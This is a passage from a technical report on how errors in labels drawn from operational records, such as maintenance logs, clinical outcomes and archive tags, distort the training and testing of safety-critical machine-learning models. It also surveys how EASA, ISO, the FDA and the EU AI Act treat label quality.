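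Leaving out the unchecked units would fix this example, but real inspectors first check the units that look worn. Suppose 100 of 1,000 units are defective, and inspectors find 60 of them by checking the 200 that look worst. The true defect rate is 10 per cent, but the recorded rate is 6 per cent if the unchecked units are included and 30 per cent if they are left out.

#### Selective labels

In the selective labels problem, which Lakkaraju and colleagues studied in 2017, a human decision determines whether anyone sees the outcome. The usual example is bail, as in *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (2022). A court wants to predict whether a defendant will fail to appear for trial, but past data include this outcome only for defendants whom a judge released.

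The problem affects testing as much as training. D'Amour (2025) notes in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* that the evaluation data come from the same decision system that developers hope to improve.

*Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) makes two assumptions to get a single answer from such data. The first, "missing at random", is that the decision is unrelated to the outcome among cases with the same recorded inputs. The second, "overlap", is that every kind of case has some chance of selection.

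In an invented example, judges consider 1,000 defendants whose files look identical and release 600, of whom 60 fail to appear. If the other 400 would have behaved the same way, the rate of failure to appear for all 1,000 would be 10 per cent. But the judges may have detained those 400 because of something they learned in court that isn't in the file. Without assuming that the two groups would behave alike, the rate could be anything from 6 per cent, if all 400 would have appeared, to 46 per cent, if none would.

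Overlap is also hard to defend. As *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) points out, some cases are so easy for people to decide that their outcomes never enter the data. Treatment can have the same effect. If hospitals sent every asthmatic pneumonia patient to intensive care, no number of records would show how these patients fare without it.

#### Learning from positive and unlabelled examples

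Many records don't even show which cases somebody checked, only some confirmed positives among cases whose status is unknown. Elkan and Noto (2008), in *Learning Classifiers from Only Positive and Unlabeled Data*, worked with a protein database that has this problem. Biologists add the proteins they know belong in it, but nobody lists the ones that don't. In a sample of 4,906 unlabelled proteins, the researchers' group had manually identified 348 that belonged in the database.

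The method assumes that every true positive has the same chance, *c*, of getting a label, whatever its inputs. The probability that a case has a label is then *c* times the probability that it is positive, so dividing a model's estimate of the first probability by *c* gives an estimate of the second. Developers who only need to rank cases can skip the division, because it doesn't change the order.

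In the earlier example of 100 identical-looking pumps, suppose that 30 were failing and all 18 marks in the records were correct. Then *c* is 18/30, or 0.6, and dividing the model's output of 0.18 by 0.6 gives the true probability, 0.30.

Finding *c* is harder. Elkan and Noto estimate it by averaging the model's output over labelled positives that it did not train on. In a simulation where the true value was 0.2, their estimate was 0.1928. Their derivation assumes that the inputs of each labelled positive leave no doubt that it is positive. The pumps don't meet this condition. The model's average output for the marked cases is 0.18, and using that as *c* gives 0.18 / 0.18 = 1, which would mean that all 100 pumps were failing. When healthy and failing pumps look alike to the sensors, developers need another way to estimate *c*, such as thoroughly inspecting a sample.

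The two types of component violate the main assumption, because *c* is 0.8 for one and 0.2 for the other. With equal numbers of each, the overall *c* is 0.5, and dividing by it gives defect rates of 16 and 4 per cent, still a fourfold difference. Dividing each recorded rate by its own *c* gives 10 per cent for both. A factory that keeps its inspection schedules may be able to make this correction. In general, the chance of a label varies from case to case, a setting that *Learning from biased positive-unlabeled data via threshold calibration* describes as particularly challenging.

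### When a model influences its own labels

Once a model is in use, its output affects whom people treat and what they check, and those actions produce the labels for the next version. Suppose the factory retrains its model every year and has 100 units of each type, but can inspect only 100 units in total. If it divides the inspections in proportion to the recorded defects, 8 to 2, inspectors again check 80 units of one type and 20 of the other, and again find eight defects and two. The new data then appear to confirm the old model. If the factory instead inspects the highest-scoring type first, that type takes up all 100 inspections. The recorded defect rates become 10 per cent and zero, because defects in the other type go unrecorded.

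Interventions can make a model's output swing back and forth. Say a hospital gives extra treatment to any group with a predicted risk above 8 per cent. The vulnerable group from the earlier example, with an untreated risk of 20 per cent, qualifies. Doctors treat 90 per cent of its members, and the recorded risk falls to 6.5 per cent. A model retrained on that year's data puts the group below the threshold. If doctors then treat only 10 per cent, the recorded risk rises to 18.5 per cent, or 185 deaths per 1,000 patients instead of 65, and the group qualifies again. Training on several years of data would dampen the swings, but the predictions would still understate the untreated risk.

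The first model was right, but it would score badly if tested on that year's outcomes, because most of the patients it flagged survived. Developers can't tell a successful warning from a false alarm by the outcome alone.

An aviation industry source in Air International (2023) warns that predictive maintenance could lead to more parts in which repair shops find no fault, because airlines would remove them before the shop could detect anything. If developers labelled those parts "healthy", the next model would learn to ignore the early signs that the current one had correctly detected.

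Google's repair system may have a version of this problem. It had been running for six months in more than 50 clusters of machines when Wen and colleagues described it. If it always prescribes the same repair for a given symptom, the new records can't show whether another repair would have worked better. Difficult cases go to human experts after a certain number of attempts, but those cases are not typical. The system also falls back on older, hand-written rules when its software is unavailable. If these outages are unrelated to the type of fault, the repairs made during them form a small, unplanned comparison group.

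### Recording, modelling and random checks

The easiest remedy is to record what somebody did, when, why, and what they had observed beforehand. A removal record could state whether the part was due for replacement, suspected of a fault or borrowed for another aircraft, and the shop could add its findings later. Wang and colleagues recommend combining several such sources to confirm a failure. The stated reason will be the least reliable part of the record, particularly if staff fear that describing an averted danger will expose a mistake.

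Even a good record of who was treated doesn't show what would have happened to those patients without treatment. Developers who use it to exclude treated patients will be learning from an unrepresentative sample. In the vulnerable group, doctors left 100 of every 1,000 patients untreated. If these were the mildest cases, perhaps only eight of them died. The group's recorded risk would then be 8 per cent, again lower than the comparison group's 10 per cent.

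Developers can instead model what would have happened without the intervention. This works best where physics limits the possibilities, as with two aircraft on known courses. For patients, developers must assume that the records include everything that influenced both the treatment and the result, but doctors often act on things they don't write down.

Caruana and colleagues discuss simpler repairs for the pneumonia model, each with a drawback:

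- Deleting the asthma curve treats asthmatic patients as average, although the researchers consider their untreated risk much higher.
- Redrawing the curve upwards requires an expert to choose the height, which the data can't supply.
- Retraining without asthmatic patients leaves the model with no experience of them.
- Relabelling all of them as deaths, to reflect the care they needed, mixes up needing care with dying.

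The most direct remedy for selective checking is to examine a random sample of cases, including those that nobody suspects. *The path toward equal performance in medical machine learning* (2023) warns that observational data alone can't show whether a difference between groups is real or comes from biased labels, and that a planned experiment may be needed to find out. If inspectors checked 100 randomly chosen units of each component type, they would expect about ten defects in each, and the apparent fourfold difference would disappear. The required sample size depends on the error rate that the developers need to rule out.

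Random checks take inspectors' time and can also cause harm. Pelham notes that unnecessary maintenance can make a system deteriorate faster and gives technicians another chance to make a mistake, so opening a sound gearbox to improve a dataset may reduce safety. A medical test may involve radiation or a biopsy. Rereading existing charts, or adding a harmless measurement to a visit already taking place, is easier to justify.

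Randomly withholding an intervention is much harder to justify than adding a check, because it removes protection from someone who may need it. Caruana and colleagues say it is usually unethical to alter or randomise patients' care to collect better data. A trial may be acceptable where doctors are unsure which of two treatments is better, but few doctors would be unsure whether to treat a patient in obvious danger.

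In a data centre, where the stakes are lower, a company could handle a random share of broken machines under the old repair rules and accept some extra downtime. An airline can't leave a valve in service to find out whether it fails. It can instead remove the valve and have the manufacturer run it on a test rig until it fails, although the rig may not reproduce the vibration and temperature changes of real flights.

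## What label errors do to training and to testing

A maintenance log that omits some pump failures can ruin a model or barely affect it. The effect depends on how many labels are wrong, whether the errors run mostly in one direction, and whether the sensor readings reveal which cases are mislabelled.

### How errors shift the learned probability

With enough data, a model's output approaches the probability of the label, not of the event. Let *t* be the true probability that a pump is failing, *m* the missed-positive rate and *f* the false-positive label rate. The earlier formula for the model's output then rearranges to

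learned probability = (1 − *m* − *f*) × *t* + *f*.

Suppose a pump's true probability of failure is 0.70 and the system warns above 0.5. If *m* and *f* are both 20 per cent, the model learns 0.6 × 0.70 + 0.2 = 0.62, and the system still warns. If *m* is 40 per cent and *f* is zero, the model learns 0.6 × 0.70 = 0.42, and there is no warning. The two error rates add up to 40 per cent in both cases, but the outputs end up in different places:

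| Label errors | Range of outputs | Output when *t* = 0.70 | Value of *t* at which the output reaches 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 to 1 | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| *m* = 20%, *f* = 20% | 0.2 to 0.8 | 0.62 | 0.50 |
| *m* = 40%, *f* = 0 | 0 to 0.6 | 0.42 | 0.83 |
| *m* = 0, *f* = 40% | 0.4 to 1 | 0.82 | 0.17 |

If both classes are mislabelled at the same rate, and that rate is below 50 per cent, the errors pull every output towards 0.5 but never across it, so decisions made at a threshold of 0.5 do not change. But there is no particular reason to expect equal rates in operational records. A pump log, for example, may well miss more leaks than it falsely records.

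Safety systems do not have to use a threshold of 0.5. In the earlier pump example, the threshold was 0.25. With both error rates at 20 per cent, the output reaches 0.25 when the true probability is only 0.083, so the system warns about many pumps it should leave alone. Outputs can only range from 0.2 to 0.8, so a system with a threshold of 0.1 would warn about every pump, and one that acted only above 0.9 would never act.

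The ranking of the pumps is more robust. As long as *m* + *f* is below 1, a higher true probability always gives a higher output, so a plant that inspects only its ten worst pumps would still choose the same ten. This assumes unlimited data and the same error rates for every pump.

### Why networks tolerate random errors

Rolnick, Veit and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise*, trained networks on images of handwritten digits, adding up to 100 randomly labelled images for every correctly labelled one. A network trained at the highest ratio still recognised 91 per cent of the digits in a correctly labelled test set.

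Simple arithmetic helps explain this. Of 101 labels for pictures of a 3, one is correct by design and about ten of the 100 random labels are correct by luck, so about 11 are "3" and about ten go to each of the other nine digits. The ideal model gives "3" a probability of 10.9 per cent and every other digit 9.9 per cent. The network's answer is the digit with the highest probability, so a narrow lead is enough. During training, the wrong labels push the model towards nine different digits and mostly cancel out, which leaves a weak but consistent push towards the right one.

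A model needs more correct labels when they are diluted with more random ones. To reach 90 per cent accuracy, Rolnick and colleagues needed 2,000 correct labels when each came with ten random ones (22,000 images in total), and 10,000 when each came with 50 (510,000 images). Few projects that study rare events have that many images.

The researchers also made one wrong label more common than the other wrong labels. Accuracy stayed high until that label was nearly as common as the right one. But in all these experiments the chance of an error depended only on the digit shown, so no recognisable group of images, such as 3s with a flat top, always had the wrong label.

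Accuracy also doesn't measure the probabilities a model assigns. An ideal model that gives the right digit a probability of 10.9 per cent is useless to a system that acts only when the probability reaches 90 per cent. The 2017 result is good evidence that a network trained on very noisy labels can pick the right class, but it provides little evidence about whether the network's probabilities are reliable.

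### Errors that a model can recognise

When errors depend on the input, the formula still works, but it needs separate values of *m* and *f* for each kind of input. Suppose one in 20 landed readings comes from a one-sided touchdown, and the labelling rule, which requires both weight-on-wheels switches, marks all of those readings "airborne". The missed-positive rate is 5 per cent overall, but 100 per cent for one-sided touchdowns and zero for the rest.

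If the sensors can distinguish one-sided touchdowns from flight, the ideal model gives those touchdowns a landing probability of zero. Random errors at the same overall rate would only lower its highest output from 1 to 0.95. Collecting more flights with the same switches moves a real model's output closer to the wrong answer.

Developers can measure how much a given kind of label error matters by adding it on purpose. For a driverless train's track detector, which marks each pixel of a camera image as track or not track, they can train one copy on accurate labels and another on altered labels, with the same network structure and starting weights. They then score both on separate images with accurate labels. If the scores differ by more than a limit they set beforehand, the labels need to be better. The alterations should resemble errors that annotators make, such as one annotator marking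 only the metal rails while another marks the whole track.

Islam, Ruijsink and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and refurbishing ground truth errors during training*, ran an experiment of this kind on 500 ultrasound images of the heart. Their network outlines the left ventricle, its muscular wall and the left atrium. They altered the training and validation labels in three ways:

- leaving part of a structure unlabelled,
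- enlarging or shrinking the outlines, and
- labelling one structure as another.

In the random version, errors could affect any structure, while in the systematic version they always left the ventricle incomplete, shrank the outlines, and labelled the wall as part of the ventricle.

Random errors had surprisingly little effect, even when common. Systematic errors did more damage, especially shrunken outlines and merged structures. Islam and colleagues still conclude that the network performed well with moderate levels of systematic error, affecting up to half of the images.

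That limit of one half is roughly what we would expect. The researchers chose the affected images at random, so nothing in an image showed that its label was wrong. If the wall is relabelled as ventricle in 30 per cent of the images, a pixel in the wall still has the correct label 70 per cent of the time, and the network's best answer is still "wall". Above 50 per cent, the best answer becomes "ventricle". These errors were milder than the touchdown errors because, although the mistake was always the same, it occurred in randomly chosen images. An archive in which one hospital always merged the two structures would be a harder test, because a network might learn to recognise that hospital's images.

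The comparison between random and systematic errors is also not quite even. Islam and colleagues measured the overlap between altered and original labels on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. For incomplete labels, the overlap averaged 0.85 with random errors and 0.68 with systematic ones, and for outlines 0.68 and 0.52, so the systematic errors were larger as well as more consistent. The merged labels are more convincing evidence because their systematic errors were smaller than the random ones, with an overlap of 0.74 against 0.53, and still did more harm.

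### Correcting for known error rates

Developers who know *m* and *f* can reverse the shift most simply by subtracting *f* from the model's output and dividing by 1 − *m* − *f*. For the pump with an output of 0.42, this gives 0.42 / 0.6 = 0.70. Lowering the warning threshold from 0.5 to 0.3 leads to the same decision. Dividing by Elkan and Noto's *c* is the special case in which *f* is zero and *c* is 1 − *m*.

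Natarajan and colleagues (2013) built the correction into the loss. Let *L*₁ be the ordinary loss when the label is "failing" and *L*₀ the ordinary loss when it is "healthy". Training then uses these in their place:

- [(1 − *f*)*L*₁ − *mL*₀] / (1 − *m* − *f*) for an example labelled "failing", and
- [(1 − *m*)*L*₀ − *fL*₁] / (1 − *m* − *f*) for an example labelled "healthy".

An example shows why this works. Of ten identical readings from failing pumps, with *m* = 40 per cent and *f* = 0, six have the label "failing" and four "healthy". The six contribute 6 × (*L*₁ − 0.4*L*₀) / 0.6, which is 10*L*₁ − 4*L*₀. The four contribute 4*L*₀. The total is 10*L*₁, the same as for ten correct labels.

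The cancellation is exact only on average. In a small dataset the split might be eight and two, and dividing by 1 − *m* − *f* magnifies the discrepancy. The factor is 1.7 when both rates are 20 per cent and 10 when both are 45 per cent. Subtracting *L*₀ also causes a problem, because *L*₀ grows without limit as the model's output for an example labelled "failing" approaches 1. The corrected loss therefore falls without limit, and a flexible network can keep lowering it by becoming overconfident about single examples. Patrini and colleagues (2017) described an alternative that avoids this problem by passing the model's output through the formula for the learned probability and comparing the result with the label using the ordinary loss.

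#### Why the rates are hard to know

All of these methods need the right rates. If the developers of the pump model believed that *m* was 10 per cent when it was 40, they would correct 0.42 to 0.47, and the system still would not warn. As the earlier pump records showed, developers can't work out the rates from the labels alone.

Developers can try to estimate the rates by counting the labels that differ from a trained model's predictions, but the count can be much too high or much too low. *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model* (2026) ran this kind of audit on clean labels, using two networks trained for only two passes through the data. The audit flagged 9 per cent of the examples with one network and 10 per cent with the other. More than half of the flagged examples were ones that the network had misclassified.

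Larson and Leach (2026), in *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP*, found the opposite error. RVL-CDIP is a public collection of 400,000 scanned pages, sorted into 16 types such as letter, memo and invoice. Confident learning, a widely used detection method, estimated that 2 to 6 per cent of the test labels were wrong. People who read the pages found an erroneous or doubtful label on 11.8 per cent of them. The method relies on a model trained on the labels it is checking, so when the errors follow a pattern, the model learns the pattern and the method does not flag them.

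A single pair of error rates may not fit a whole dataset. In the same collection, 1.5 per cent of the labels for résumés were wrong, compared with 31.3 per cent for letters. Separate rates for each class would account for this difference, but not for variation within a class. In the touchdown example, a developer who correctly measured an overall missed-positive rate of 5 per cent would divide each output by 0.95, which would leave the output for a one-sided touchdown at zero.

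### How label errors distort a test score

A test counts disagreements between the model and the labels. Let *e* be the model's true error rate and *r* the error rate of the labels. With two classes, the model and the label disagree when exactly one of them is wrong. If their errors are independent,

apparent error = *e*(1 − *r*) + (1 − *e*)*r*.

If a model is wrong on 0.1 per cent of test examples and the labels are wrong on 1 per cent, the model appears to have an error rate of about 1.1 per cent. In a test with 10,000 examples, that is about 110 apparent errors, 100 of which are correct answers marked wrong. A model with twice the true error rate would have about 120, so halving the true error rate lowers the apparent rate by only about a twelfth.

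In principle, developers can solve the formula for *e*, which gives (apparent error − *r*) / (1 − 2*r*), but the result is very sensitive to *r*. If the apparent error is 1.1 per cent and *r* is 1 per cent, the true error is about 0.1 per cent. If *r* is really 0.9 per cent, the true error is about 0.2 per cent, and if *r* is 1.1 per cent, it is zero. To confirm an error rate of 0.1 per cent this way, developers would have to know the labels' error rate to within a few hundredths of a percentage point. They usually have to set a target for the labels before setting one for the model.

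All of this makes a good model look worse than it is, which is wasteful but fairly safe. The danger comes when the errors aren't independent:

| Model | True error | Apparent error when 1% of labels are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Always right | 0 | 1% |
| Errors independent of the labels' errors | 0.1% | 1.1% |
| Repeats every label error and makes no others | 1% | 0 |

The model with the perfect score is the worst of the three. Training on the same kind of labels may well produce such a model if the label errors follow a pattern it can learn. *The Achilles Heel of AI* (2025) produced this effect deliberately by adding the same systematic errors to training and validation data. Validation scores still looked strong when a quarter of the labels were wrong.

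Without independence, the apparent error only sets limits on the true error. The true error can't be lower than the label error rate *r* minus the apparent error, because wherever the label is wrong and the model agrees with it, the model is wrong too. If 1 per cent of the labels are wrong and a model's apparent error is 0.1 per cent, its true error is at least 0.9 per cent. An apparent error far below *r* should therefore worry a safety reviewer, because the model must be repeating most of the labels' mistakes.

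### When the event is rare

Suppose that one reading in 1,000 comes from a failing component, and that every failure is labelled correctly but one healthy reading in 1,000 is also labelled as failing. The labels are 99.9 per cent accurate. Yet a million readings contain 1,000 correctly labelled failures and 999 healthy readings labelled as failures, so about half of the positive labels are wrong.

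A perfect model tested on these labels appears to miss half of the failures. SafeOPS faced a milder version of this risk. If its labelling rule had mistaken one Munich landing in 1,000 for a go-around, about 219 of the 773 labelled go-arounds would have been false, and a perfect predictor's measured recall would have been at most 72 per cent. The project was right to guard against this by checking labelled go-arounds manually.

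Developers often give rare positives extra weight in training, which also magnifies the effect of the label errors. Here, each positive needs a weight of about 499 for the two labelled classes to count equally. Before weighting, the ideal output for a plainly healthy component is 0.001, entirely because of the label errors. Weighting raises it to 0.33, so any threshold below that would produce an alarm for every healthy component.

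Missed positives instead make correct warnings look like false alarms, as with the overlooked sepsis patients. If the labels miss 100 of the 1,000 failures and contain no false positives, a perfect model's measured precision drops to 90 per cent. The drop is small, but engineers who investigate those alarms may try to correct the model and end up making it miss those failures too.

Correcting labels can move precision and recall in opposite directions. *RePOPE* (2025) relabelled a benchmark that asks vision-language models whether a given object is in a picture. With the new labels, the models' recall generally rose and their precision fell. In one version of the test, about half of the models' false positives had been counted as correct because the original labels wrongly marked those objects as present. The ranking of the models stayed broadly similar, but some dropped to the bottom.

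### Errors in public test sets

Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, checked test sets that researchers had long treated as correct, from ten well-known image, text and sound benchmarks. They used confident learning to flag suspicious labels, then showed each flagged example to five crowd workers, except in two very large datasets, where they checked only a sample. They counted a label as an error if fewer than three workers agreed with it.

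The workers confirmed about half of the suspected errors. The estimated error rates averaged 3.3 per cent and ranged from 0.15 per cent for handwritten digits to 10.1 per cent for quick drawings. The rate was about 6 per cent for ImageNet, a set of photographs that has long been the standard test of image classifiers.

These are minimum figures, because the workers saw only what the algorithm had flagged. When experts examined a further sample of ImageNet photographs, spending over a minute on each instead of five seconds, they found problems with 16 per cent of the unflagged ones. That raised the estimate for ImageNet to nearly 20 per cent. The share of false labels is lower, because in more than half of the unflagged problem cases the photograph showed two things and the label named one of them. Only 3.2 per cent of the unflagged photographs had one label that was clearly better than the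 one given.

Correcting the test labels hardly changed the ranking of 34 ImageNet models on the full test set. But when Northcutt and colleagues looked only at the 1,428 photographs for which the workers had agreed on a different label, they found that the larger models were better at reproducing the original mistakes. With the corrected labels, NASNet, a large network, fell from first to 29th on these photographs, and ResNet-18, a much smaller one, rose from last to first.

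The method itself produced part of this reversal. A ResNet-50 network flagged the photographs, and the corrected label was the alternative that ResNet-50 had predicted, once the workers had agreed with it. Models similar to ResNet-50 were therefore bound to do well on these photographs, and ResNet-50 itself rose to second place. The study also can't show whether the larger models learned the errors from the training data or whether researchers had gradually selected designs that did well on the flawed test. Its forecast that ResNet-18 would overtake ResNet-50 if such errors made up 9 per cent of the test set, instead of 3, is based on the same photographs.

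#### A litigation archive as a benchmark

The 2026 audit by Larson and Leach doesn't have this weakness, because people reviewed every page, not just those flagged by a model. The review took seven undergraduate volunteers about two years. The audit is also closer to the subject of operational records, because its pages came from lawsuits against American tobacco companies and their category tags were made for legal discovery rather than for training models.

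About 10.5 per cent of the labels were wrong. Roughly half of the mislabelled pages fitted none of the 16 categories, and another 3.8 per cent of the collection belonged in a different category. The errors were systematic. Of the pages relabelled from "letter", 84 per cent were memos. The same confusions occurred in the training, validation and test sets, as expected, since all three came from a single archive.

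The test set contained 1,166 pages with a corrected label. LayoutLMv3, a network that uses a page's image, text and layout, gave the original, wrong label for 75.8 per cent of them and the right one for 15.7 per cent. A simple linear classifier based on word counts gave the original label for 56.8 per cent and the right one for 34.6 per cent. This agrees with the finding of Northcutt and colleagues about larger models, but contrasts with the experiments on handwritten digits, where larger networks coped better with random errors. The ability to learn subtle patterns makes a model less sensitive to random errors but more likely to reproduce systematic ones.

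The choice of test labels changed which model scored higher. On the original labels, LayoutLMv3 scored 94.8 per cent, against 93.1 for a linear classifier that combined word counts with ready-made image features. After Larson and Leach corrected the labels and removed the pages they could not settle, the linear classifier led by 94.8 to 94.6. That final margin is tiny, but a developer who saw only the original scores would have thought LayoutLMv3 clearly better.

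A model can reproduce a wrong label on a page it has never processed before by using an artefact of how the documents were handled. During the litigation, someone stamped an identification code on nearly every page, and the codes reflect a page's place in the archive, which is related to its label. When Larson and Leach erased the codes from the test pages, the image models' agreement with the original labels fell by 12 to 18 percentage points on pages with no single right answer or an unsettled one, but by only 2 to 4 points on the remaining pages. The models had been using the codes mainly where the content of the page did not support the label.

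A placeholder page in the archive is an even plainer example. It reads "IMAGE NOT AVAILABLE ONLINE", and most copies are labelled "advertisement". All 45 classifiers that Larson and Leach trained on the original labels predicted "advertisement" for every copy in the test set, including the 11 with a different label.

Retraining on corrected labels showed how much harm the original test had failed to measure. On the archive's own test pages, with corrected labels, LayoutLMv3 scored 2.7 points higher than it had originally. On 1,002 pages from other sources, it improved from 83.7 to 97.2 per cent. Nearly all of that gain came from handwritten pages. Models trained on the original labels had recognised at most 31 per cent of them, and the retrained ones recognised 93 per cent. On the pages from other sources, models that use only a page's image gained 10 to 16 points, while those that use only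 its text gained one to five.

LayoutLLM has the best published score on the original labels, 98.8 per cent, which means it disagrees with them on 480 of the 40,000 test pages. Even if all 480 were among the 1,166 pages with a known better label, the model would still have repeated the wrong label on the other 686. Its developers have not released the trained model, so nobody else can score it on the corrected labels.

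#### Collections of hard cases

Test sets made of difficult examples are especially prone to label errors. Engineers often build them from cases that existing models appear to get wrong, and these include cases where the model is right and the label is wrong. In the earlier example of a model with 0.1 per cent error and labels with 1 per cent, about 91 per cent of the apparent failures are correct answers marked wrong, so a test set built from those failures would consist mostly of mislabelled examples.

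*Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) examined ImageNet-Hard, a benchmark of difficult photographs. The estimated share of wrong labels was 36 per cent based on human labels and 37 to 58 per cent based on automated judges. For the five most accurate models, 42 to 48 per cent of the apparent errors were on photographs flagged as mislabelled. Hawkins and colleagues recommend that an independent team try to break a safety-critical model. Such a team would collect failures in much the same way, so someone has to check which are real before the developers start repairing the model.

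## How label quality objectives are set

A label quality objective is a target for the labels in a dataset, usually a maximum error rate for one class. For example, a team might decide that no more than one touchdown in 1,000 may have the label "airborne". Regulators and standards bodies in aviation, road transport and medicine expect developers to control label errors, but generally let them set the maximum rate. Developers must derive that rate from the system's safety requirements and then show that the labels meet it.

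### What EASA asks of labels

EASA published Issue 2 of its *Concept Paper* in March 2024. It is non-binding guidance on what the agency is likely to expect from companies seeking approval ("applicants"). Most of it consists of numbered objectives, many with "anticipated means of compliance", which describe the evidence EASA thinks would satisfy them.

Under objective DA-04, an applicant has to write data quality requirements (DQRs), which are stated conditions that a dataset must meet. They apply to all data for training, testing and verification, and cover at least:

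- the relevance of the data to the intended use,
- the ability to determine where the data came from,
- the annotation process,
- format, accuracy and resolution,
- traceability from the origin of the data to their final use,
- protection against corruption in storage, processing and transmission,
- completeness and representativeness, and
- the independence of the training, validation and test sets.

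The means of compliance for DA-04 start from ED-76A, an existing standard for aeronautical data such as runway positions. Accuracy has a clear meaning for such data because a surveyor can measure where a runway is. For machine learning, EASA adds the quality of the annotated data but does not define how to measure it. If only one case in 1,000 is positive, an applicant could require 99.9 per cent of labels to be correct and meet that requirement with a dataset in which every positive case is labelled negative.

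Objective DM-02-SL ("SL" stands for supervised learning) requires the applicant to ensure that the labelled data satisfy the DQRs. The applicant also has to create, refine and review written annotation requirements, and people or software must label every data point according to them. If another company does the labelling, the applicant decides which DQRs that company must achieve. A vague requirement, such as "accurate" labels, gives the applicant no clear basis for rejecting a delivery.

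For accuracy, EASA expects applicants to identify several kinds of error, including errors already in the source data, sensor errors, errors from relying on a single source, and errors that people or tools introduce while cleaning the data. It also lists annotation errors, "especially" those of manual annotation teams. That emphasis could mislead a team that takes its labels from operational records. The rule that required both weight-on-wheels switches to close mislabelled every one-sided touchdown, even though it involved no manual annotation.

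For traceability, applicants should be able to trace each dataset back to its source data through every intermediate version, and show that each operation is reproducible. For data from outside the company, the applicant may treat a later stage as the origin, such as the delivery of an airline's maintenance log, but has to explain how the data were managed before then. Much of the damage to labels happens in those earlier stages, so this explanation deserves as much scrutiny as the applicant's own processing.

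In a safety-related application, the test set should be independent, sharing no data points with the training and validation sets. EASA may accept some overlap where the stakes are low. It also prefers real-world test data, with synthetic data for conditions such as the edge of the flight envelope. However, if a network imitates an existing high-fidelity model, that model can produce all the test data. Separate sets can still get their labels from the same faulty switches, so an applicant worried about systematic errors needs to add a data quality requirement (DQR) on label independence.

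EASA does not set a maximum error rate, but it connects the applicant's figure to safety. Applicants must validate their data quality requirements (DQRs) and pass any that don't trace to a higher-level requirement to the people who assess the safety of the whole system. EASA also expects stricter DQRs for more critical functions. It does not say how to derive a figure from the safety assessment. Werner, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation*, note that there are no regulatory guidelines on the methods and tools for meeting EASA's objectives in general.

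### From guidance to rules

In November 2025, EASA issued Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07, which would turn expectations about trustworthy AI into detailed specifications. EASA presents the proposal as its response to the requirements for high-risk systems in the EU's AI Act. The proposal covers all branches of aviation in general terms. *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* (Unmanned Airspace, 2025) reported that EASA planned a second proposal for 2026 to connect the framework to the existing rules for each branch. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reported in September 2026 that the agency was moving towards such requirements.

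The requirements for labels change mainly in legal force. In Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, EASA lists the data requirements as traceability, independence between datasets, quality controls, labelling where necessary, and ongoing verification. An applicant who followed the 2024 guidance would recognise all of these except the emphasis on ongoing verification. EASA's description includes no maximum error rate.

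EASA (2026) has also proposed extending its guidance to other AI techniques and more autonomous systems in Issue 03 of the *Concept Paper*, which it opened for comment until 12 August. In a paper for a September conference of aviation regulators, EASA (2026) suggested that regulators ask applicants how they selected and labelled their datasets. It also wrote that an AI tool may not need formal qualification if someone fully and independently verifies its output. A program that labels training data would presumably count as such a tool, and checking only a sample of its labels would not be full verification.

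EASA expects to refine its means of compliance as industry standards appear. The most relevant is ED-324, called ARP6983 in the United States, which EUROCAE (2026) describes as the first international standard for industrial best practice in this area. According to slides on a 2025 draft by SAE International and EUROCAE, the first issue covers only supervised learning that stops before the system enters service. It applies to crewed and uncrewed aircraft and to air traffic management. Developers can't use it for anything more critical than software level C, the middle of the five levels, or the equivalents for ground systems. Requirements on the whole system would guide data quality, which suggests that ED-324 will also let applicants set the figures.

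The standard is late, and EUROCAE's WG-114 page still lists ED-324 as a draft, with a target date of 31 December 2026. The first SAE ballot ended in April 2025 with about 1,800 comments, and the committee then aimed to publish in June 2026. The supporting information and worked use cases have a target date of June 2027, and they might show how applicants should choose a label error rate.

### Cars, medical devices and the AI Act

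The AMLAS guidance of Hawkins and colleagues covers machine learning in any autonomous system. Under it, developers write requirements for the relevance, completeness, accuracy and balance of their data, choose the figures themselves, and justify the requirements by reference to the model's safety requirements. The 10 per cent limit on oversized boxes for the pedestrian detector of Gauerhof and colleagues illustrates such a requirement.

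ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), part 3 of the ISO/IEC 5259 series, sets requirements for an organisation's data quality system. These requirements cover how the organisation manages quality, so it could run an exemplary system and still have a poorly chosen target. For road vehicles, the 2024 specification ISO/PAS 8800 has developers derive dataset requirements from the safety requirements on the AI system, without fixing an error rate for all vehicles. *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026) includes ISO/PAS 8800 among the emerging standards for assuring AI.

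In medicine, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) focuses on the reference standard, the best available method of establishing each patient's true condition. Its January 2025 draft guidance on AI-enabled devices asks manufacturers to explain how they established the reference standard. If clinicians supplied the answers, the manufacturer should describe their qualifications and how much their answers differed. The FDA leaves the acceptable error rate to be argued case by case. IEC's *Artificial intelligence enabled medical devices* (2025) provides a broader framework for managing data for these devices from planning to disposal, including labelling.

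The EU's AI Act comes closest to a general legal standard. Article 10 requires the data for high-risk systems to be as free of errors as possible, in view of the system's purpose. *Data requirements under the EU AI Act* (2026), from the German engineering association VDE, confirms that the article covers training, validation and test data. But the lowest achievable error rate is a poor guide to the rate that a use can safely tolerate. The best obtainable labels for sepsis may still be too inaccurate for an unsupervised alarm, while much worse labels may be adequate for deciding which pumps to inspect first.

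The original law would have applied these rules from August 2026, or from August 2027 for AI in certain regulated products. The European Commission's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025) proposed moving those dates to no later than December 2027 and August 2028. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, adopted in July 2026, amended the timetable. According to its preamble, late technical standards caused part of the burden on developers.

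The same regulation narrows the meaning of "safety component", one of the categories that can make a system high-risk. The provider must intend the system to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. A pump-failure model sold only to save on maintenance may therefore fall outside Article 10, even if a plant comes to rely on it for safety. The regulation also extends, under strict conditions, the permission to use sensitive personal data for detecting bias. A hospital would need this permission to compare label errors between ethnic groups.

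### From a hazard to a label error rate

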